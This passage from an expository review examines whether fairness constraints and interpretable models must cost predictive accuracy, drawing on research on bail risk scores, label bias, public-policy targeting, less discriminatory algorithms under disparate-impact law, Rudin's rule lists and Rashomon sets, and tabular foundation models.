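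The last row of the table depends on a judgement about which factors a court may legitimately consider. If every factor counted as legitimate, the constraint would have no effect and there would be no trade-off. American courts might also reject separate thresholds by race, regardless of the size of the trade-off, because a judge using them could release a black defendant and detain an equally risky white one. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect courts to review such racial classifications under the strictest constitutional standard.

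A court can also choose a rule between the single threshold and exact parity. Threshold rules remain optimal when the law allows false positive rates to differ by a set amount, so an analyst can vary that amount and plot the lowest crime rate for each, which gives the Pareto frontier. The same method works for detention rates. In Broward County, the frontier for detention rates runs from a gap of 22 percentage points with no added crime to no gap with 9% more crime.

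The frontier between these ends is probably curved. The first exchanges add almost no crime because they involve people just above and just below the same threshold, and later exchanges add more because they involve people further apart in risk. If defendants were evenly spread over the relevant range of risk, closing half the gap would add about a quarter as much crime as closing all of it, or roughly 2% here. Better information can also shift the whole frontier. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest collecting more data to reduce errors for everyone, or replacing jail with community supervision so that each error does less harm.

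### When the records are wrong

In all of these figures, an arrest counts as proof of a crime and no arrest counts as proof of innocence. If the records contain label bias, the measured effect of fairness on accuracy can be the opposite of the true effect.

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 100 job applicants, 50 of them qualified. The company's records wrongly list 20 of group B's qualified people as unqualified. One classifier is right about everyone, and another copies the records.

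| Classifier | Selected from A | Selected from B | Accuracy against the records | Accuracy against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right about everyone | 50 | 50 | 90% | 100% |
| Copies the records | 50 | 30 | 100% | 90% |

Moving from the copier to the correct classifier raises accuracy by ten points, but an analyst who has only the records would conclude that equal selection lowers it by ten points.

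However, requiring equal selection improves accuracy only if something else leads the program to select the qualified people. The company could also meet the requirement by selecting 30 people from each group, turning away 20 qualified members of A. Or it could select 50 from each group but fill the 20 extra places in B with people who really are unqualified. Both rules also score 90% against the records, but only 80% against the truth.

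In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) proved that this happens under certain conditions. In their model, group B makes up a share r of the population. The best possible classifier for each group selects the same share of people and errs at random with the same probability η (eta), which is below one half. It follows that both groups contain the same share of qualified people.

Only group B's records are biased. Each of its qualified members stays in the data with probability β₁, and each unqualified member with probability β₀. The record keepers then list each remaining qualified member as unqualified with probability ν (nu). A program learns from these records under a constraint called equal opportunity, which requires it to select the same share of the recorded qualified people in each group. With unlimited data, the classifier that best fits the biased records under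 this constraint is the best classifier for the true data, provided that:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₁(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₀] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₀ − ηβ₁(1 − 2ν)] > 0

If the first sum is negative, rejecting everybody fits the records better than the true best classifier does, and if the second is negative, accepting everybody fits them better.

For example, suppose group B is a quarter of the population, the best classifier is wrong about 20% of people, and the records include everyone but mislabel 60% of B's qualified members. Of the people the best classifier would select from B, 80% are qualified, but the records show only 32% as qualified. A program without a fairness constraint would therefore reject all of B. Under equal opportunity, it could do this only by rejecting all of A too, which would add many more recorded errors than it removed. Both sums are positive (0.36 and 0.66),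 so the program finds the best classifier. If B were half the population, the best classifier were wrong about 30% of people, and the records mislabelled 80% of B's qualified members, the first sum would be −0.16 and the program would reject everyone.

The proof assumes that the mislabelling is random. The people still recorded as qualified are then a representative sample of all qualified people, so the true best classifier satisfies equal opportunity even on the biased records. But if the company's 20 mislabelled applicants all came from one district, a program could learn to reject applicants from that district. Equal opportunity would not prevent this, because the program would still select everyone recorded as qualified in both groups.

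Related constraints can fail where equal opportunity succeeds. Suppose half of each group is qualified, but half of B's qualified members are missing from the data. Only a third of B's remaining members are qualified, so requiring equal selection rates forces the program to select unqualified people. Equalised odds, which requires equal false positive rates as well as equal opportunity, still works when people are missing but not when they are mislabelled, because the records count a mislabelled person selected by the correct classifier as a false positive.

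*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the theorem to any data distribution and any set of candidate models. The central assumption is still that the most accurate model in the set is already fair, and that model must also meet a robustness condition.

### Simulated bias and ideal data

In most real datasets nobody knows the unbiased labels, so researchers have had to simulate them. In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), Wick, Panda and Tristan treated the recorded reoffences in the COMPAS data as the truth and added label bias of varying severity. They also removed cases until both groups reoffended at the same rate. They trained ordinary and fair classifiers on the biased labels and scored them on both the biased and the original labels using F1, which combines precision and recall.

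The fairer classifiers sometimes scored worse than the ordinary classifier when measured against the biased labels, as earlier research had found. They scored better when measured against the unbiased labels, and their lead grew as label bias increased. Wick and colleagues acknowledge that this may look circular, since they assumed the truth was fair. But they point out that a classifier that guesses at random is also fair, so the assumption does not guarantee that a fairer classifier will be more accurate.

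They also ran the test without equalising the groups. Enforcing fairness then reduced accuracy when label bias was low, even when accuracy was measured against the unbiased labels, and improved it only once label bias was severe enough. In another experiment, they left some of the protected group's positive cases out of the training data. Two of the fair methods took their statistics from this unrepresentative sample, overcorrected, and lost accuracy. A third, which equalised average predictions on a large unlabelled sample without this bias, improved both fairness and accuracy.

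Bias in the features, rather than the labels, can also create a trade-off. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) attributes the trade-off to features that separate qualified from unqualified people less clearly in a disadvantaged group, perhaps because of past differences in opportunity. It measures this separation by Chernoff information, which for two bell curves with the same variance is the squared distance between their averages divided by eight times that variance.

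Suppose half of each group is qualified and unqualified people average 1 on a test. Qualified people average 4 in group A and 3 in group B, and all scores have a standard deviation of 1. The Chernoff information is 1.125 for A and 0.5 for B. With the best cut-off for each group, the test misclassifies 6.7% of A and 15.9% of B, and it rejects the same percentages of qualified people. An employer could lower B's cut-off until it rejected 6.7% of B's qualified people, but B's overall error would rise to 18.8%. It could instead raise A's cut-off until it rejected 15.9% of A's qualified people, but A's overall error would rise to 9.1%. Either change would achieve equal opportunity but reduce accuracy, even though every label is correct.

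Dutta and colleagues prove that if a fair classifier is less accurate than possible on the observed data, there is an ideal distribution of the data on which it is both fair and optimal. A trade-off on one dataset therefore need not hold on another, but the proof does not show that the ideal distribution describes any real population. Their result on data collection, which is easier to apply, gives a condition under which adding features makes the qualified and unqualified members of a group easier to separate. If a second test separated qualified from unqualified applicants in group B as well as the first does in group A, the employer in the example could equalise the error rates without making either group's worse.

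### Evidence from hospitals and public agencies

The best-known real case of a misleading label comes from American health care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a program used to select patients for extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict health spending as a proxy for health need. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The program could therefore predict spending accurately and still underestimate Black patients' need. Illness, unlike qualification for a job, is also documented in medical records, so the researchers could compare the scores with a more direct measure of need.

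*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) tested, without changing the labels, whether fairness reduces accuracy. It studied four programmes that could help only a limited number of people or cases. Three came from the researchers' work with government agencies, and the fourth used public data from DonorsChoose, a website where teachers raise money for classroom projects.

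| Programme | Outcome predicted | Cases selected | Share of all cases with the outcome | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | 500 | 12% | Race |
| Housing inspection, San Jose, California | Safety violation within a year | 500 | 43% | Neighbourhood income |
| Dropout prevention, El Salvador | Pupil does not return next year | 10,000 | 25% | Over-age pupils and others |
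| Classroom fundraising, DonorsChoose | Project not fully funded in four months | 1,000 | 24% | School poverty |

The team measured performance by precision, the share of selected cases that did have the outcome. For fairness they used recall, the share of all cases with the outcome that the programme reached. Equal recall across groups is the same as equal opportunity. If 1,000 white and 500 Black residents are heading for jail, a programme that reaches 200 of the white residents should reach 100 of the Black residents.

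To equalise recall, the researchers ranked the people in each group by predicted risk. For each position in the ranking, they calculated the share of the group's positive cases that a programme would have reached by that point. They merged the rankings in order of that share and took names from the top until the list was full, which gave the number of places for each group. They then retrained the model on newer data and filled those places from a later cohort to test whether the adjustment would still work in the following period.

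Without adjustment, recall in Johnson County was 40% to 100% higher for white than for Black residents, depending on the period, and the disparity in El Salvador was as much as 250%. After adjustment, recall for white and Black residents was nearly equal. Results for Hispanic residents, about 11% of each cohort, also improved but varied more.

Average precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any programme, or about 5 people on a list of 500 and 100 pupils on a list of 10,000. None of the changes was statistically significant (p-values from 0.47 to 0.84). Since the team had only five to ten test periods per programme, the small size of the changes is better evidence than the lack of significance. The models were also accurate enough to be useful. Their precision was about twice that of random selection in three programmes and more than four times in Johnson County.

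The researchers also tried a more elaborate method, choosing the most precise model for each group separately and combining the models' selections. Precision stayed about the same, but this method was worse at equalising recall when a group was small, probably because the model that looked best on a few cases often did so by chance.

The derivation for bail helps to explain why these trade-offs were so much smaller than in Broward County. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that a short list has a high cut-off, with many positive cases just above and below it, so a programme can swap people from one group for people from another without losing much precision. El Salvador's list covered about 3% of pupils, whereas the Broward rules detained 30% of defendants. The researchers expect larger trade-offs where programmes can select more people, or where the data predict outcomes much less well for one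 group. The fairness rules also differed, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

The agencies' labels may also be biased. A jail booking depends on police decisions as well as a person's behaviour, so equal recall for bookings does not necessarily mean equal recall for people who need mental health care.

### Real differences and unobservable truths

Some recorded differences between groups are real. *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* (Cofone, 2025), a conference draft by an Oxford law professor, gives the example of melanoma, which is more common in people with lighter skin and can be reliably diagnosed by examining a biopsy under a microscope. Suppose 20 of 1,000 lighter-skinned patients and 2 of 1,000 darker-skinned patients have melanoma. A perfect program would flag 20 and 2. If the hospital required the program to flag equal numbers from each group, it would make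 at least 18 mistakes by sending healthy people for biopsies, missing cancers, or both.

In the records, this case looks just like that of the job applicants. In both, one group has more positives, and equal selection lowers measured accuracy. Only outside evidence about how the labels arose can show that equal selection corrects errors in one case and creates them in the other. For crime, that evidence is disputed. Cofone cites a meta-analysis in which police were consistently more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that heavier policing can distort arrest records but think the problem is smaller for violent crime. They cite research in which the racial distribution of people arrested for violence matched victims' reports and people's own accounts of their offending. If they are right, most of the loss they measured is real. If violent arrests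 are also heavily biased, nobody can calculate the true loss from the Broward data.

Cofone's main argument is that a model always predicts a measurable stand-in rather than the thing that matters. A hiring program, for instance, may score how closely applicants resemble people the company hired before, because no data exist on who would have been a good employee. A fairness constraint can lower accuracy on the stand-in but raise it on the real target, so Cofone concludes that there is no general trade-off. In Cofone's view, a real trade-off exists only if three conditions hold: the definition of fairness does not itself include accuracy, the stand-in tracks the target closely, and the stand-in is unbiased.

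The third condition fits the results of Blum and Stangl and of Wick and colleagues, but the first is mistaken. Cofone argues that rules such as equalised odds cannot conflict with accuracy because they compare error rates. But a program can equalise error rates by making more errors in the group it used to serve better. In Broward County, equalising false positive rates led to an estimated 7% more violent crime. The second condition is too strict, because a constraint can worsen predictions of the real target even when the stand-in tracks it only loosely.

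Choosing a target and a fairness rule is partly a moral decision, and Cooper and Abrams have criticised research on the trade-off for not examining its normative assumptions.

### When simplicity works against fairness

Fairness can also conflict with interpretability. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2019), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, studied simplified rules that treat people with different records as if they were the same. They assumed that people with the same full record are equally qualified whatever their group, but that fewer members of the disadvantaged group have strong records. They proved that for any such rule, some more complex rule selects better-qualified people and more people from the disadvantaged group.

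Suppose a lender can make 100 loans and has 100 applicants from each of two neighbourhoods. In the north, 80 applicants belong to group A and 20 to group B, and 70% of each group would repay. In the south, 20 belong to A and 80 to B, and 40% of each would repay. If the lender considers only the neighbourhood, it gives every loan to the north. Seventy borrowers repay, and 20 of the loans go to group B. If the lender can use payment histories to identify the 110 applicants who would repay, it can choose 100 of them at random. All 100 repay, and about 42 of the loans go to group B.

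The neighbourhood rule is easier to understand but worse for both the lender and the disadvantaged group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe historical redlining similarly, saying that lenders based decisions on neighbourhoods and ignored information that would have shown many minority applicants to be creditworthy. The theorem guarantees that a better complex rule exists, but a developer may not find it, and an arbitrary complex model may not be fairer.

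### Less discriminatory algorithms

The question in American discrimination law is the narrower one of whether a particular firm could have used a fairer model that served it equally well. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, an applicant can challenge a neutral-looking policy that disadvantages a protected group. The firm can reply that the policy meets a business need, but the applicant can still win by producing an alternative that meets the need equally well with less disparity. In the terms used for the bank's credit models, that alternative is a fairer model within the accurate set. By early 2025, several federal and state regulators had told firms to look for such alternatives themselves.

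Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, point out that a model's results on existing data cannot settle such a case. Anyone who knows the data can write a rule that memorises past outcomes and achieves perfect accuracy on one dataset and no disparity on another, but that rule would be useless for new applicants. They therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that a court can reasonably expect to be at least as accurate as the firm's model, with a significantly smaller gap in selection rates. The court may have to consider how complex the alternative is, since a complex model is more likely to have fitted chance patterns in the data.

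Another difficulty arises when a firm chooses arbitrarily between two models that look equally fair during development, and the one it rejected turns out to be fairer on later applicants. A plaintiff can then present the rejected model as an alternative, although the firm had no way of knowing it would be fairer. Laufer and colleagues would judge whether the firm did wrong using only the data it had when it chose, but they see a case for using all the data to decide which model it should adopt next.

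They also calculate when a firm can truthfully say that no equally good model without disparity is possible. They define utility as the true positive rate minus λ (lambda) times the false positive rate, where λ is the relative cost of a false positive. Let group 1 have the higher share of positive cases, b₁ against b₂. The groups have n₁ and n₂ members, and the whole population contains P positive and N negative cases. A classifier with no disparity can match the firm's utility if and only if that utility is at most:

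U* = 1 − min(n₁/P, λn₂/N) × (b₁ − b₂)

The derivation starts with a perfect classifier, whose utility is 1 and whose disparity is b₁ − b₂. The firm can shrink the disparity by rejecting qualified members of group 1 or by accepting unqualified members of group 2. The two terms inside the minimum give the utility lost per unit of disparity removed by each method, and the firm uses the one that loses less utility. With 1,000 people in each group, 60% and 40% of them qualified, and λ = 1, U* is 0.8, which in this balanced population corresponds to an accuracy of 90%. A lender whose model is right 75% of the time therefore cannot argue that an equally accurate model with no disparity is mathematically impossible.

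This is compatible with the bail result, in which parity always brings some loss unless the thresholds coincide, because the two analyses differ in what the decision-maker knows. Corbett-Davies and colleagues compare rules that use the information available when the court decides, and assume that the court already has the best risk estimates from that information. Laufer and colleagues allow any assignment of decisions to people, including ones that require knowing the outcomes in advance. Their formula therefore refutes a claim of impossibility, but it does not show that a lender could build the fairer model from its data.

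Finding the least discriminatory algorithm is also computationally hard. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether a fairer classifier of equal utility exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. But they also show that a firm with full information about the population can efficiently find a classifier as close to the best as it likes, and they conclude that computational difficulty is a poor excuse if the law counts only significant improvements.

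They tested a very simple search on two public datasets, German Credit and Adult, which records whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. They trained 10,000 versions of each model by resampling the training data or changing the random seed. They then repeatedly drew 100 versions, picked the one with the smallest disparity on a validation set, and compared it with the average of the 100 on new data. The table gives the changes for Adult. Utility is again the true positive rate minus the weighted false positive rate.

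| Model and search | Change in disparity | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampling | −0.045 | −0.011 (not significant) |
| Logistic regression, resampling | −0.017 | −0.019 |
| Random forest, new random seed | −0.006 | +0.013 |
| Random forest, resampling | −0.010 | +0.012 |

For the random forest, the fairer choice was also slightly better for the firm, but it shrank the gap in selection rates by at most one percentage point. For logistic regression, the fairer choice lost some utility. On German Credit, none of the searches reduced disparity significantly, probably because the dataset is small and the models had little disparity to begin with. A search designed to reduce disparity directly might reduce it further.

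The search often missed the fairest model. For the random forests trained on the Adult dataset, the model that looked fairest on the validation set was also the fairest on new data only 30% to 37% of the time. Some scholars have proposed penalising firms that considered and rejected a fairer model. Laufer and colleagues object that a firm searching in good faith will regularly reject models that later prove fairer.

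A regulator with limited data faces the same uncertainty when it judges a firm's model. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a statistical test for whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. Such an alternative must be at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair as the firm's model, and strictly better in at least one of these respects. The test assumes that the firm's model is already on the frontier, so that no such alternative exists, unless the data provide strong enough evidence against this. With a small sample, a firm could therefore pass even though a fairer and equally accurate model was available.

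## From 2018: whether interpretable models predict less well

A plaintiff who asks for a less discriminatory algorithm assumes that several different models are about equally accurate, so a firm can choose among them on other grounds. Cynthia Rudin of Duke University made the same assumption about interpretability. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim covers high-stakes decisions such as bail, lending and medical treatment, and is strongest for structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age or the number of late payments. On such data, she wrote, neural networks and boosted ensembles often perform no better than logistic regression or a rule list once an analyst has prepared the inputs well. She accepted that some high-stakes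 task might require a black box, but she had not come across one in her work on health care, criminal justice, energy and credit.

Rudin also criticised DARPA's chart for implying that everyone works with one fixed dataset. In practice, analysts look at a model, find problems in the data, correct them and train again. Her team did this in New York City when predicting failures in the electrical grid from repair tickets, inspection reports and cable records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Because the team could read its models, it could correct errors in the data and drop false assumptions about how the records had arisen. Its most accurate predictors were sparse models, which use only a few inputs. This is an example of the strong form of complementarity, and it does not contradict the inequality because the data changed. Rudin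 gave no figure for the improvement.

### Three rules against a secret score

Rudin's best-known example is a rival to COMPAS, the program that scores American defendants. CORELS, an algorithm that she developed with colleagues, learned these rules from the Broward County records:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
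3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On those records, the rules and COMPAS have similar rates of true and false positives, but COMPAS needs more than 130 factors for each defendant. If staff enter each factor wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one mistake.

CORELS looks for the rule list with the lowest value of:

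share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, a rule stays in the list only if it removes at least one percentage point of error. Older methods such as CART add one condition at a time and then prune, so they can end up with 200 conditions where five would predict equally well. CORELS finds the best possible list on this measure, and it took less than a minute on the Broward data. This matters because the single trees in Breiman's comparison came from CART. Rudin thinks earlier researchers mistook the limits of their algorithms for limits of interpretable models, according to *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report on her speech by the professional society INFORMS.

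However, COMPAS is a weak comparison. Experts designed it by hand, and it is a black box only because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if the owner published it. The three rules therefore show that courts gain no accuracy from the secrecy, but they provide little evidence about whether a complex learned model could do better. Rudin cites two other studies on that question, in which standard and interpretable machine learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

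### The FICO contest

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a fairer test, a public contest using about 10,000 applications for home equity credit. Entrants used 23 inputs from credit records to predict whether each borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. About half of the borrowers did. According to Rudin, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. When FICO announced the winners, it described the task more broadly, as creating models with both high accuracy and explainability. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model and received the contest's Recognition Award.

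Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, describe the model in full. It sorts the inputs into ten groups of one to four related items, such as those about late payments or the age of the applicant's accounts. Each group produces its own estimate of the risk of default, and a second formula combines the ten estimates:

risk from group k: rₖ = σ(bₖ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ))

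final risk: r = σ(b + Σ αₖrₖ)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. Each fⱼ is a step function that assigns points based on one input. One input is an outside estimate of creditworthiness, where higher values are safer. An applicant gets 0.768 points for a value below 81, another 0.595 if it is also below 76, 0.748 more if below 71 and 0.782 more if below 64. The model then subtracts 1.094 from everyone with a recorded value, so an applicant at 33 gets 1.799 points and an applicant at 73 gets 0.269. Since none of the steps can be negative, a higher recorded value never adds points, which is the monotonicity that lenders want.

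The team compared its model with others using tenfold cross-validation, which means training on nine tenths of the data, testing on the rest, and repeating until every case has been used for testing.

| Model | Accuracy, team's prepared inputs | Accuracy, original inputs | AUC, prepared inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | n/a | 0.806 |
| Single-layer additive model | 73.6% | n/a | 0.805 |
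| XGBoost (a boosted ensemble) | 73.2% | 70.9% | 0.800 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 69.9% | 0.801 |
| Two-layer neural network | 73.1% | 68.4% | 0.800 |
| CART decision tree | 71.2% | 70.2% | 0.771 |
| Random forest | 69.7% | 67.9% | 0.757 |

The prepared inputs are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a value is below 76. The team chose the cut-offs for how well they separated defaulters from the rest. The prepared inputs helped every model. The additive model leads XGBoost on the original inputs by 2.9 points, but most of that lead comes from the preparation, which a black box can use too. When the models use the same inputs, the lead is 0.6 points. Accuracy varied by about two points from one test sample to the next, so it is sensible to call the result a tie. Efron's warning about new methods also applies here, since the team that designed the additive model trained its rivals.

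A tie was enough to refute the contest's premise as Rudin describes it. Yet the team did not expect lenders to be eager to copy its model. It conceded in its contest entry, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), that an interpretable model "is not usually desirable from a business perspective". A company that charges for each prediction could lose its income if customers could calculate the predictions themselves. Firms can therefore prefer black boxes for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

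### Why a large accurate set might contain a simple model

Rudin did not explain these results by supposing that the world is simple. She argued instead that finite data often leave room for a large accurate set, and that a large set of varied models "probably" includes some that people can read. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, made this more exact with a quantity they call the Rashomon ratio:

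Rashomon ratio = number of models in the accurate set / number of models in H

If the ratio is 1%, a model picked at random from H has a 1% chance of being accurate. If H contains 100,000 models, and 526 simple ones are scattered through it as if at random, the chance that none of the simple models is accurate is only about 0.5%. To be similarly confident that at least one simple model is accurate, H would need roughly 100 simple models if the ratio were 5%, and more than 5,000 if it were 0.1%.

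One accurate simple model is all the bank needs. Let H_C be the set of simple models, m the number of training cases and ε the tolerance. If at least one simple model has a true error within ε of the best in H, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

L(h*) − √[(ln|H_C| + ln(2/δ)) / 2m] ≤ lowest training error in H_C ≤ L(h*) + ε + √[ln(1/δ) / 2m]

With 10,000 past loans, a million candidate rule lists and a tolerance of one point, the bank can be 99% sure that its best rule list will have a training error between 3.1 points below and 2.5 points above the true error of the best model of any kind. A bank that trains only rule lists will therefore find one whose training error is close to the best black box's error on new applicants. Because a million models is a small number in machine learning, the rule list's own error on new applicants will not be much higher than its training error.

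The proof assumes that an accurate simple model exists. One would be likely if simple models were scattered randomly through H, but Semenova, Rudin and Parr say that such scattering is artificial. Real simple models might cluster in a part of H where nothing predicts well. The researchers also give a more realistic condition, under which every complex model has a simple one close to it and small changes to a model cause only small changes in its loss. A large enough set of accurate models must then contain a simple one. But nobody can check directly whether a given problem has a large enough set, because that depends on the models' true errors.

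They suggest checking indirectly whether the accurate set is large by comparing several standard algorithms with quite different forms. If these perform about equally well on a dataset, the set is probably large, and a search for an interpretable model is more likely to succeed. They also studied 52 public datasets, allowing increasingly deep decision trees or increasingly flexible curves. On all 52, the best model's error fell and then levelled off, while the accurate share of models began to shrink. Past that point, more complexity hardly improved even the fit to the training data.

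### Why noise helps simple models

Many outcomes that matter to courts, banks and hospitals depend partly on chance. Whether someone reoffends may depend on whether they find a job, which no court record can predict. Such noise brings the error rates of good and mediocre models closer together. Suppose a complex model is wrong about 5% of cases and a simple one about 10%, and then chance reverses 30% of the outcomes. The complex model's error becomes 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 32%, and the simple model's becomes 34%. The gap shrinks from five points to two, so a bank that accepts two points of extra error can now use the simple model. In general, if chance reverses a share ρ of outcomes, every gap is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ. This fits a theorem by Semenova, Rudin and Parr that random noise in the outcomes never makes the true accurate set smaller.

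*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes in four steps a further effect that occurs when data are limited.

| Step | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Noise makes a model's loss vary more from case to case | Proofs for several kinds of noise |
| 2 | More variation means a larger gap between training error and true error | Proof of an upper bound on the gap |
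| 3 | Analysts notice the gap and switch to simpler models | Experiments with decision trees and boosted ensembles |
| 4 | A larger share of the simpler models is accurate | Proof for full decision trees under two assumptions; measurements on 19 datasets |

In the first step, a model that is wrong about 10% of cases has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If noise reverses 20% of outcomes, its error rises to 26% and its variance to 0.19. The main term in the second step's bound grows with the square root of the variance, so it rises by almost half. For the third step, the team added noise to four real datasets and used cross-validation to choose the depth of a decision tree. The chosen trees became shallower as the noise increased.

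The fourth step is mostly counting. With ten yes-or-no inputs, there are 40 possible trees that are one question deep, 16,000 that are two deep and about 2.6 billion that are three deep. Most of the additional trees are inaccurate, so the share of accurate trees falls as trees get deeper. The proof assumes that every leaf of an accurate tree is right clearly more often than wrong, and that some of the inputs are useless on their own.

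The team also measured the effect of noise directly by reversing up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets and listing every accurate tree up to four questions deep. On average, the number of accurate trees rose with noise. COMPAS and FICO, which are noisy to begin with, had more of them than cleaner datasets such as Car Evaluation. But the team acknowledges that the evidence linking noise to large sets of accurate trees is mostly experimental. The experiment also measured accuracy against the best shallow tree, so a large share of accurate trees does not show that any of them matches the best black box.

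*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues that analysts have to simplify noisy data, even when a complex process generated them, to avoid fitting the noise. That is true for a bank with 2,000 past loans, but with a million loans, a complex model can average out much of the noise and learn any complex pattern beneath it. Noise still narrows the accuracy gap between simple and complex models, but analysts no longer have to choose the simpler one because of it.

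A few months before the noise paper, Crook and colleagues objected that Rudin gave no independent reason to think that accurate sets are usually large or that large ones contain simple models. The 2023 results give a reason to believe the first claim in fields where outcomes are unpredictable. The second is still a conjecture outside the special cases. Crook and colleagues add that a decision tree is no longer readable if it needs thousands of branches to reach the accurate set, so an accurate tree is not always interpretable.

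### Comparisons across many datasets

Theory does not establish how often an interpretable model is accurate enough, so researchers have measured it. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* describes a comparison on nearly 100 benchmark datasets for classification, including pricing, medical diagnosis and bankruptcy. On almost 70% of them, a simple model such as a small decision tree or a short linear formula could replace the black box without loss of accuracy. On the other 30% or so, the simple model was less accurate, but the article does not report by how much. It advises companies to train a simple model first and use a black box only if it performs better.

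Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared interpretable models, focusing on additive ones. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, describe the results as strong evidence against the presumed trade-off, though from a narrow selection of datasets. Their own, far larger study ran sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, 137 for predicting a number and 79 for choosing between two classes. It shows how much performance depends on which interpretable method a developer picks, but not what the developer would lose by giving up black boxes, since all sixteen methods are interpretable. For predicting numbers, two methods usually did best: a boosted form of the additive model, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. For classification, no method led consistently, and a dataset's characteristics were little help in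 predicting which would do best. So a bank that finds one interpretable classifier worse than its ensemble still knows little about how well the best interpretable classifier would do.

The gap can be wide if developers try only the oldest methods. In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) compared logistic regression and decision trees with a random forest, XGBoost and a neural network on seven datasets. They also tested XNNTab, their own interpretable network. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the classes.

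| Dataset | Cases | Better of logistic regression and tree | Best of three black boxes | XNNTab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 0.701 | 0.716 | 0.700 |
| Churn (customers who leave) | 10,000 | 0.735 | 0.751 | 0.752 |
| Adult (income) | 48,842 | 0.787 | 0.815 | 0.795 |
| Spambase (junk email) | 4,601 | 0.921 | 0.957 | 0.948 |
| Car (evaluations of cars) | 1,728 | 0.932 | 0.974 | 0.955 |
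| Covertype (kinds of forest) | 581,012 | 0.844 | 0.942 | 0.878 |
| Gesture (phases of hand movements) | 9,873 | 0.448 | 0.638 | 0.634 |

The black boxes lead on every dataset, by less than 0.02 on the two about bank customers and by 0.19 on Gesture. The noise argument explains part of this pattern. It is hard for any model to predict whether bank customers will repay or leave, and the gaps on those two datasets are small. On Covertype, the best black box is nearly always right, the data are plentiful, and the gap is about 0.1. Gesture does not fit the argument, because no model predicts it well but its gap is the widest. The comparison leaves out additive models, so it probably overstates how much predictive performance a developer would lose by insisting on an interpretable model.

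XNNTab closed almost the whole gap on Gesture but only about a third of it on Covertype. It trains an ordinary neural network, splits the network's internal signals into separate features and predicts from a weighted sum of them. A second program then searches for a short rule to describe each feature, such as "aged 20 or under and working less than 25 hours a week". Elhadri and colleagues overstate the result when they call it fully interpretable. The rules they list for Adult cover between 24% and 82% of the cases that strongly activate each feature, and an average prediction on Covertype combines 115 features.

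### Whether tabular foundation models reopened the gap

When Rudin wrote in 2018, the strongest black boxes on tabular data were mostly boosted ensembles. TabPFN and TabICL have since raised the standard, and nobody can follow how either arrives at a prediction. Both are transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, and their developers train them in advance on many datasets; for TabPFN, these were millions of synthetic ones. A bank gives the model its table of past loans and the new applicants, and the model predicts the applicants' outcomes in a single pass, without further training. The first TabPFN could handle 1,000 past cases. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) reports that version 2.5 handles 50,000 and matches complex ensembles that take four hours to tune, and that TabICL can handle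 500,000.

Miftachov and colleagues tried to make TabICL's last step readable. In their version, KernelICL, the transformer still turns every loan into a list of numbers, but the prediction is then a weighted average of past outcomes:

predicted outcome = Σ wᵢyᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if past borrower i repaid and 0 otherwise. The weights wᵢ add up to 1 and are larger for borrowers whose numbers resemble the applicant's. If three past borrowers have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the second defaulted, the predicted chance of repayment is 70%. A loan officer can look up those three files. The team uses perplexity to measure how many files the officer would need to check. It equals 20 if the weight is spread evenly over 20 borrowers. On 55 datasets, KernelICL performed about as well as existing tabular foundation models.

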